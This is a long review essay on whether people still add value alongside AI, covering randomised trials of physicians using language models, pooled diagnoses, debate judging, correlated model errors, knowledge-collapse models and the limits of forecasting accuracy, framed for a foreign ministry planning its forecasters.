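In three randomised trials, physicians had access to a language model, which was also scored alone. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, reports the results. The table's last column shows how much of the model's lead over unaided physicians was closed when physicians had access to it.

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
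|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (50 physicians, GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Decisions about managing patients (92 physicians, GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Listing possible diagnoses for published cases (20 physicians, PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

In every trial, physicians with the model scored between physicians alone and the model alone. On diagnostic reasoning, the model alone scored 92%, but having it improved physicians' scores by only two points. They must have missed much of its potential help, either because they disagreed with it or because they did not ask it the right questions. On patient management, they gained nearly all of the model's advantage over physicians alone, but that advantage was much smaller. The two GPT-4 trials used only six and five written cases, so the exact shares of the advantage that physicians gained mean little.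 All three trials tested models that are now several generations old.

### Pooling diagnoses with a formula

Physicians may know things that a model does not and still be bad at using its advice. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, avoided this problem by combining models' diagnoses with those of physicians who had not seen the models' answers. They took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had submitted to an online platform for 2,133 written cases, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

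Their formula gives a diagnosis one point for each list that ranks it first, half a point for each that ranks it second, a third of a point for third place, and so on. It multiplies each source's points by a weight based on how accurate that source has been on other cases, then adds them up. Suppose one physician and two models each have a weight of 1. The physician lists the correct diagnosis first, and each model lists it second, below a different wrong one. The correct diagnosis gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points, and each model's first choice gets only 1. The correct diagnosis tends to collect points from several lists, while the points for wrong answers are spread over thousands of possible diseases.

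Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups made up only of physicians or only of models. Four of the five models beat the average physician, but adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved the results of all five. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30–38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55–65% of the time. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, particularly when they were wrong, which limits what a second model can add.

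The combination beat both partners, which is strong evidence of synergy, and the evidence comes from far more cases than most experiments on teams. But the physicians and models didn't interact, so the result shows what people's knowledge can add, not what happens when a physician and a model work together. Zöller and colleagues suggest letting a physician see the pooled list before making the final diagnosis, which would again raise the question of when to follow it.

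It is also unclear how much of the improvement would remain with today's models, because adding physicians helped the best model least. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains in a clinic would probably be smaller. However, the models had to give five diagnoses, while physicians could stop at one, so measures that count any correct diagnosis in the top five may understate what physicians knew.

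### Microsoft's diagnosis study

AI systems have since moved much further ahead of physicians on written cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of its MAI-DxO system, in which some AI agents propose diagnoses while others choose tests or look for inconsistencies. The system starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask for further information, as a doctor would. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was correct 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

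The physicians could use reference works and the internet. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* reports that without these resources, they scored only 22% on the hard cases. The system also chose tests that would have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' choices.

These were simulations based on existing records. When a record lacked the result of a requested test, software could make up a plausible one. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the emergency cases included only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the other reference diagnoses may also be wrong.

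The study compares AI with physicians but does not test them working together, so it cannot show whether physicians would improve the system's diagnoses. The scores indicate that this would be hard. If the two made independent errors, only the physician would be right in about 6% of the hard cases, and only the system in about 53%. Someone who always knew which to believe could raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. But a physician reviewing the system's answers would face about nine cases in which only the system was right for each one in which only the physician was, or about five to one in the emergency cases. Physicians probably also find the cases the system gets wrong difficult, so they would be able to correct even fewer of them.

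Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system directly. The study will compare the system with physicians working without it, so it will not test a human-AI team either.

### Searching for a word together

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which people and AI agents build on one another's ideas. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess received a score for how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds. In each round, a new player saw the best guess so far and its score, then made ten guesses. Some groups consisted only of people and others only of copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In mixed groups, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or an AI agent, and did not tell people that some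 guesses might come from AI.

Mixed groups had the highest average score, 87.8, and AI-only groups the lowest, 65.3. The AI agents kept guessing words close to the best one so far, even when its score was poor, and only 37% of the guesses in an AI-only game were distinct words. People were more willing to abandon a bad lead and try something unrelated, while the AI was quick to follow up a good one. The AI's guesses became more varied and more successful when it played with people, but people scored about the same with or without AI agents. Human-only groups were slower to find good words but had caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds.

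Part of the benefit came from mixing different players, whether or not they included humans. Groups that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, about a third of the way from Gemini alone to the mixed human-AI groups. Giving the AI agents more information about earlier guesses, or making their output more random, did not help. These results cover only two models given a simple instruction to guess a word, and other models might explore more.

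The game also removes the main difficulty in deciding whether to trust advice, because it scores every guess. Only the best guess passes to the next player, so a poor one wastes a turn but cannot displace a better one. Physicians and people checking hotel reviews get no such scores. Creative work resembles the game when people can easily test their ideas, for instance by running code, but less so when judging an idea is as hard as having it. The result also fits the earlier pattern that teams tend to do well when people are the stronger partner, since people were better than AI at this game.

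### People judging debates between AI systems

Advice from two AI systems that disagree might make it easier to tell when one of them is wrong. AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about, and about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic.

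Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when people could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Reading both sides may help people resist a persuasive but wrong adviser, but the only direct evidence is that the debate group improved and the other group did not.

Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy further. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the debates and combined their votes, giving more weight to more confident members. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% for these groups and from 43.1% to 62.5% for groups with equal votes. The percentages imply about 72 groups, so weighted voting got about two more groups right than equal voting did. More confident judges were still more accurate. Among judges who had read a debate, accuracy was 61% overall and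 74% for those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Those who discussed it in groups of two to four were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. In mixed groups, one person discussed the debate with two AI models, and the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. But the researchers had assigned each model to argue for a different answer, so the person was hearing a second debate more than working with a team to find the truth.

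The paper's title refers to improvement rather than accuracy. GPT-5.2, one of the weaker models that served as judges, was right 84.8% of the time before reading any debate and 90.4% afterwards, well above the best human groups. The comparison is not fair, because the human judges were non-experts whom the researchers had selected partly for their false beliefs. Still, as with the hotel reviews, the people improved but remained the weaker judges. Debate was less reliable for other models. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, but a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

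## How human and machine errors differ, and whether the difference will last

When researchers pooled separate diagnoses from physicians and language models, the physicians improved the result because they sometimes recognised illnesses that the models missed. A weaker judge can improve on a stronger one's answers only if it makes different mistakes or knows something the stronger one does not. Both conditions could become rarer as AI improves and more people rely on it.

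### Language models often make the same mistakes

Different AI systems often make the same mistakes, which limits how much the foreign ministry could reduce errors by averaging the answers of several systems instead of involving people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

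Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often in their errors, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the first set, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer adds only about two points. Buying a second leading model from a rival company may therefore bring less variety than the ministry would expect.

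Part of this pattern may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six more. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement. Accurate models fail mainly on flawed or unusually tricky questions, which would make their errors look alike even if they reached their answers quite differently.

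Newer tests in specialist fields also show shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably contributed too. It also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group collectively knew the answers. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, 15 people guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

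*FrontierMat* (2026) tested five general-purpose models on problems from materials research. All five failed on the same 129 problems, and on 81 of those at least three models gave the same wrong answer. But experts had checked that the wrong options were mistakes a competent colleague could make, so people might well choose them too.

People might make the same errors that models share, so better evidence comes from studies that gave people and models the same task. In studies using altered headlines and medical cases, the models' errors overlapped more with each other's than with people's. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do.

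### What machine crowds gain from variety

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning. Groups of three models forecast the answers to 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others used three copies of one model. Each model made a forecast, saw all three forecasts with their reasoning, and then revised its own. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is −ln(p) when the forecast gave probability p to what happened, so lower is better.

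| Group | Background information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

The improvement in the first row is like raising the probability given to the outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It was the only statistically significant change (p = 0.017), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing four groups. The contrast with copies that had the same information is somewhat stronger, at about 2.5 standard errors assuming the two results are independent. Three different models also did better than three copies before any deliberation.

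Schneider and Schramm had expected models to benefit from pooling facts. Their experiment could not test this because the facts they supplied, summaries of forecasters' comments, did not make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate.

Adding more bots to a team helps much less than one might hope. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with its professionals. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, but the results were too noisy to tell which size was best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about fifty members.

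The early plateau could occur whether or not the bots shared most of their errors. If all members are equally accurate, averaging four of them achieves three-quarters of the reduction in squared error that averaging an infinite crowd would, and averaging ten achieves 90%, however correlated their errors are. The correlation determines how large the full reduction is. The decline after ten bots probably occurred because Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new one tended to be weaker than the last. Metaculus suggests trying strong bots that complement each other instead. One developer already combines complementary models within a single bot, which finished 11th and includes Grok because its forecasts correlate weakly with those of other models.

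A crowd can also make better use of its weak members by learning how much weight to give each member. Douven fitted weights for 15 models on 160 questions, then tested them on 94 that resolved after all the models' training had ended. The weighted combination was more accurate than any single model and than the usual averages. A simple weighted formula did about as well as a neural network. Machine crowds can gain from variety much as human crowds do, so the ministry may be able to get some of the variety it needs from other machines.

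### Mistakes that people rarely make

People would be most helpful where machines fail at things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

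The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with such errors than with errors involving text and symbols.

A person could correct many of these mistakes at a glance, but it is hard to tell from the exam how often they occur in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for surprising failures. They started with examples that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The best models also scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough, so asking the same model repeatedly might reveal many of its lapses without a person's help.

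This human advantage is also shrinking. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months. Google is running a competition until 15 December to find everyday questions that models still get wrong.

AI models already outperform people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests understanding of the positions of objects in a scene, including how a movement changes them. People correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relative position, such as which object is closer, and 71.3% of questions about whether things are within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%. On these figures, the model is better at both kinds of question and has a larger lead on the second, although the paper concludes that people and models have different strengths. The comparison is rough because people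 and models answered different subsets of the questions.

People's mistakes on this test followed a pattern too. On questions about depth where the movement changed the answer, they were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. When two people answered the same question, both were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 4% expected if each is right about 80% of the time and they err independently. Combining many people's answers would therefore leave some of these errors uncorrected.

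### Facts that nobody has recorded

Even an AI that never reasoned badly would lack facts that nobody had given it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about governments in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) explain why Hayek thought no board could have that information.

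Some knowledge is local. A shipper knows which lorries will travel half-empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words, as an experienced baker may know by touch when dough is ready. Even if everyone could write down what they know, no single mind could take it all in. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people on the spot.

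Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens all three obstacles. A retailer's head office can now learn more about local tastes from sales records than a shopkeeper once knew. AI can learn some tacit skills from recordings of experts at work, including transcripts of what they say and measurements of where they look. It can also process far more information at once than a person can. The trend predates modern AI. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to favour and when to hand out free samples.

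Their mathematical model is of a company with a head office and local managers. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, the company does best when they control their own shops, because control gives them more reason to learn about their customers. If the knowledge can be transferred, two forces compete. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that value the manager could achieve without head office. With two managers, central control is certain to be better if

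λ > 1 + 3α.

With N shops, of which head office can process information about only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 shops and α is 0.1. If head office can keep track of only 20 of them, coordination has to make effort about 5.5 times as valuable to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, coordination only has to make effort just over 10% more valuable.

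People remain useful after their knowledge is recorded, but in a different way. Suppose a ministry's AI gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting, based on everything published. A diplomat then learns that one of the commanders has moved his family abroad, which is twice as likely if the ceasefire is about to fail as if it will last. That lowers the chance to about 54%. The diplomat could correct the AI's forecast, or could enter the news into the system and let the AI revise it. If the AI makes the revision, the ministry still needs the diplomat as an observer but may no longer need the diplomat's judgment. The exception is tacit knowledge, such as a feeling that a negotiator is bluffing, which the diplomat may be able to express only as a different forecast.

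Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people keep some advantages, such as reading faces and handling rare situations with little data, but expect these to shrink as AI improves. The advantage in rare situations may already have shrunk. Microsoft's diagnosis system far outperformed generalist physicians on very hard cases from a medical journal, and a disease that doctors rarely see can still be well described in print. People will probably keep their advantage longer in situations that nobody has written about, or that are changing faster than anyone records them.

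### What people themselves want

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) notes that Hayek's dispersed knowledge also includes people's preferences. Predictions about preferences differ from predictions about lorries or ceasefires because no later event settles whether they were right. If an AI predicts that a patient would prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, the main test is what the patient thinks after considering the choice.

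AI can still infer a lot from people's choices. Online shops already predict what customers will buy, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that such predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes. But choices are ambiguous evidence of what people want. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may badly want to quit, and a system could predict every purchase without learning this. It could ask, but then it would depend on the person's own account.

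An AI may also change people's preferences while helping them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites work by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that writing with an AI assistant significantly affected people's opinions. If people come to want what an AI suggests, it will predict their choices better without having understood what they wanted before.

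People can be wrong about what they want, and they often misjudge what they will enjoy. Even so, their knowledge of their own wants seems the kind of human knowledge most likely to keep its value as AI improves, because an AI has no independent way to check most of it. This knowledge is of limited use for other questions. For example, knowing what one wants from a ceasefire does not help much in forecasting whether it will last.

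### When everyone consults the same system

People's errors may also come to resemble the AI's because people use it. Suppose each of the ministry's 100 forecasters typically misses by 20 percentage points and the AI misses by 10, with errors unrelated to theirs. Each forecaster then looks at the AI's forecast and moves halfway towards it. The effect on the crowd depends on how many errors the forecasters already shared:

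| Correlation between forecasters' own errors | Use of AI | One forecaster's typical miss | Miss of the crowd's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0 | Everyone moves halfway | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | None | 20 | 11.1 |
| 0.3 | Everyone moves halfway | 11.2 | 7.5 |

When forecasters mix an AI's forecast into their own, each becomes more accurate, but the effect on the crowd's average depends on how their original errors were related. If those errors were independent, the average becomes much worse, because every forecast now contains part of the AI's error and averaging cannot remove it. If the forecasters already shared many errors, the average improves, because the AI's forecast dilutes those shared errors.

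Real crowds usually share errors, so consulting an AI may often make their average more accurate. But the ministry already has the AI's forecast. If it averages that forecast equally with the crowd's in the last row, it unknowingly gives the AI three-quarters of the weight, and the typical miss rises from 7.5 to 8.0. It would do better to collect people's forecasts before showing them the AI's, then combine the two itself. Schneider and Schramm collected the models' forecasts in this order. Forecasters who see an existing answer first tend to add less to it, as Tiwari and colleagues found with language models.

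Some evidence suggests that using AI makes people's work more alike. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which people who wrote with ChatGPT produced texts more similar to one another. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. Not all of this is shared error, since good judges should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But when one model underrates an applicant, another is more likely to do so too.

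AI can also broaden what a group considers. It seems to have done so in the word-guessing game and the debate experiment described earlier, where people saw AI contributions that differed from their own ideas or from one another. A ministry would lose that benefit if its staff all asked one system the same question.

### Why people might stop learning

In the longer term, people who can ask an AI may have less reason to learn things themselves or to publish what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues show how this could destroy a society's shared knowledge, an outcome they call knowledge collapse.

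In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms, which is worthless without the general knowledge. People who study a problem learn about their own case and add slightly to the general knowledge everyone shares. For example, a programmer who fixes a bug may post the solution on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. But people get no reward for this contribution, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to study. The AI gives advice about particular cases and, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

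General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let X be the precision of what is publicly known, meaning one divided by the variance of the best public estimate. In each generation,

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + E) + d,

where E is the precision that people's efforts add and d is how much the world changes. With d = 0.1, keeping X at 1 requires an E of about 0.11, while keeping it at 0.5 requires only about 0.026. So when knowledge is scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter.

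Whether knowledge recovers depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people's effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. In the model, halving a small X reduces the payoff from studying to about 71% of what it was, because people are less likely to have the general knowledge that makes their other knowledge useful. Knowledge then recovers if the elasticity is below 4. At 2, for example, effort falls to half its earlier level, which is more than the quarter needed. At 6, it falls to an eighth and knowledge shrinks further.

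Below that line, more accurate AI advice reduces the long-run stock of general knowledge but does not push society into a state it cannot recover from. Above it, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with more than a certain amount, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises that amount, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much the society started with. Under a further technical assumption, people's long-run welfare falls once AI advice becomes accurate enough, whatever the elasticity.

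People who take the advice make better decisions with less work, so none of them has a reason to stop. The harm falls only on later generations. In the model, sharing general knowledge more widely always helps. But for large communities, the accuracy at which collapse occurs rises only with the logarithm of the community's size, so each doubling raises it by about the same small amount.

Early evidence is consistent with the first step of the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a reply to the model, cites a 25% decline in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the fall in activity there to people asking AI instead, and cite similar findings for Wikipedia on topics that ChatGPT covers well. But fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge, because the questions people now ask an AI may be routine ones that Stack Overflow had already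 answered many times.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. A value above 4 means that cutting the payoff by 10% reduces effort by more than a third. That seems too high for medicine, where compulsory training guarantees a minimum of learning, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. It is more plausible for volunteers who answer strangers' questions online.

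The reply also criticises the basic model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. This assumption is a serious weakness, since AI already contributes to mathematics, including the formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that Kelly and colleagues mention. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension of the model. If this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for what people learn, a collapse can still occur, but some general knowledge survives. If AI could fully replace human learning, society's knowledge would not collapse, though people's contribution to it might.

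The model also omits some of people's reasons for adding to general knowledge. It includes nobody whose job is to produce it, such as scientists and journalists. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations do not overlap, and argues that including older people would change the results about stability. This would matter if older people teach younger ones for reasons other than improving their own decisions. But AI could also weaken this teaching. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level tasks, so novices lose the chance to learn tacit skills from experts. A foreign ministry that stopped asking junior staff for forecasts might have no good senior forecasters some years later.

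One proposed remedy, as summarized by the MIT Stone Center, is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this remedy politically infeasible and prefers better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. Deliberately giving patients or investors worse advice would also be hard to justify when the case for doing so depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured.

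Pooling knowledge is a safer remedy, but whether it helps depends on how the system is designed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems that combine what people know. In the paper's model, specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people's knowledge worse in at least one respect. The model also shows that a system that updates too quickly does not reliably improve learning.

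## What present results say about the long run

A foreign ministry deciding how many forecasters to train for the 2040s has little evidence except results from 2025 and 2026, most of them from forecasts of events a few months away. To extrapolate to the 2040s, it has to make three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that AI's accuracy will keep improving, that the questions in forecasting contests resemble the ones that will matter, and that earlier cases of machines catching up with people are a fair guide.

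Trend lines have a good record so far, having predicted AI's parity with superforecasters to within about a month. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month on a scale derived from Metaculus's results. GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, professional forecasters about 35, and a perfect forecaster about 100. At that rate AI would pass the professionals in about six months and reach 100 in six and a half years. Nobody expects it to reach 100, because some events are partly random. The trend must flatten somewhere, but people disagree about how far above the best humans it will do so.

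### How much of the future anyone can predict

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI performance on many tasks would level off at about the human level, because people are already close to the limit and most of the remaining error is irreducible. They think AI can far surpass people in only a few tasks, such as chess, where human limitations are severe. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

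The best evidence for a low ceiling is older than language models. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models. For American football, a crude baseline used only the home teams' 58% win rate, and a slightly better model added each team's record over its last 16 games. For films, the baseline predicted average revenue every time, and the better model used the number of screens and web searches for the film.

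| What they predicted | Measure of the typical miss | Crude baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final point difference | Points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, whether the home team wins | Probability | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, opening-weekend revenue | Factor | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's in football and 6% smaller for films (measured on a logarithmic scale). Whatever traders knew about injuries, tactics and star actors added little accuracy beyond what two or three basic facts provided.

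Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the paper, applied this result to AI in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a July 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday. He thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than the best people at forecasting them.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in August in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. His main objection is that whether 3% is small depends on the comparison. Learning which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the football error by 0.8 points, and moving from that model to the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's contribution was therefore half as large as that of knowing who was playing. (Alexander calls these percentage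 points, but they are points on the scoreboard. The ratio is right either way.)

He also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, and the simple model was still only half a point worse than the market. The gap was also small for film revenues, which nobody designs to be unpredictable.

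Alexander's comparison with geopolitics is more persuasive. Sports markets improve on a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.04 on the Brier score, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13, so a limit taken directly from sport would be far too low for world events. But part of the difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. We also cannot infer from a large improvement over guessing how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

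The football study has the same gap. The market's squared error was about 16% smaller than the crude baseline's. The remaining error could be pure chance or include patterns that nobody in 2008 knew how to find. Two methods can have similar scores because both are near the limit of what can be predicted or because both rely on the same public information.

Alexander offers three rough estimates of where AI might stop on the Metaculus scale:

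- 56, if AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models;
- 65, if AI's lead over Samotsvety, a leading human forecasting team, matches that team's lead over ordinary professionals;
- 85, if top forecasters are as far from perfect as top chess players seem to be.

He calculates that, when a market stands at 50% and the event later happens, such systems would on average give it probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%. These improvements are larger than they sound. A well-calibrated system that moved each 50% price to either 64% or 36% would be right about the direction 64% of the time, so it would give the actual outcome a probability of 54% on average. Its Brier score would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25.

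The two higher estimates are fragile because they depend on a score of 50 for Samotsvety that comes from the team's own published record. One of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. A score of 40 would reduce the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5. The estimate of 65 would then fall to 45, and the chess-based estimate to between 50 and 55.

### What parity does and does not settle

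The near ties of 2026 fit both the view that people are close to the limit of forecasting and the view that they are far from it. AI should catch up with people under either view, and keep improving after that only under the second. The results do refute a stronger view, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not hold, that machines would remain clearly worse than trained forecasters.

Alexander expects a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer by mid-2028. That timeline seems about right for distinguishing a plateau at 35 from continued progress, since two more years of the trend would bring AI to about 52. Detecting a plateau at 56 would take longer, because AI would need more than two years to reach that level. The tests would also have to be larger than the recent matches to detect a small lead.

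A fair test of the prediction also needs a rule about which tools people may use. "Simple automated tools" presumably excludes a leading AI forecaster, because people with access to one could match it by copying its answers, so the prediction could never fail. The ideal human side would be a practised team, but no leading AI lab has accepted Good Judgment's open invitation to compete with its superforecasters, according to the company's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

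It is also unclear how much the result would show. Narayanan and Kapoor offered their predictions as a way to tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, but their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has since stressed that the core of their thesis is its account of how technology and society interact, not any specific impact. Reeves thinks forecasting is a poor test because he considers it a rare exception. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, as it is becoming at mathematics and programming. If he is right, finding a ceiling in forecasting would be no reason to expect one in engineering or military planning.

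A low ceiling on accuracy would keep people level with AI, but neither could then improve the other's forecasts much. For events with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. If the ministry's crowd and its AI each miss the true chance by 10 points, with independent errors, each scores 0.22 and their average scores 0.215. If both are close to the limit and miss by only 2 points, each scores 0.2104 and their average scores 0.2102. Adding the crowd's forecast to the AI's would improve the score by 0.005 in the first case but only 0.0002 in the second, even though the crowd is as accurate as the AI in both.

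If the ceiling on accuracy is high, people contribute less as AI makes fewer errors. They therefore remain useful as judges for decades only if the ceiling is high and AI stops improving well before reaching it, or if they know things the AI does not. Such knowledge also raises the ceiling. Someone who follows the news may give a ceasefire even odds of holding, while the commander who plans to break it knows that it will almost certainly fail.

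### Questions that contests rarely ask

Even a clear AI lead in the contests would be evidence about only one kind of question. Ministries often ask another kind, about what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes several kinds of question on which AI's performance is still largely unknown.

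A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance that a ceasefire lasts if a ministry recognises a rebel government. About a year before the essay, the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. Its experts expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best superforecasters. They are preparing a new benchmark. Progress will be slow to measure because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If the conditions have a 10% chance on average, a contest needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 that can be scored.

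Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Suppose governments tend to recognise rebels only once the fighting has nearly stopped. Ceasefires would then last longer after recognition even if recognition did nothing to prolong them. The ministry wants a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without recognition, all else being equal. An AI could approximate this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which no human team would work through.

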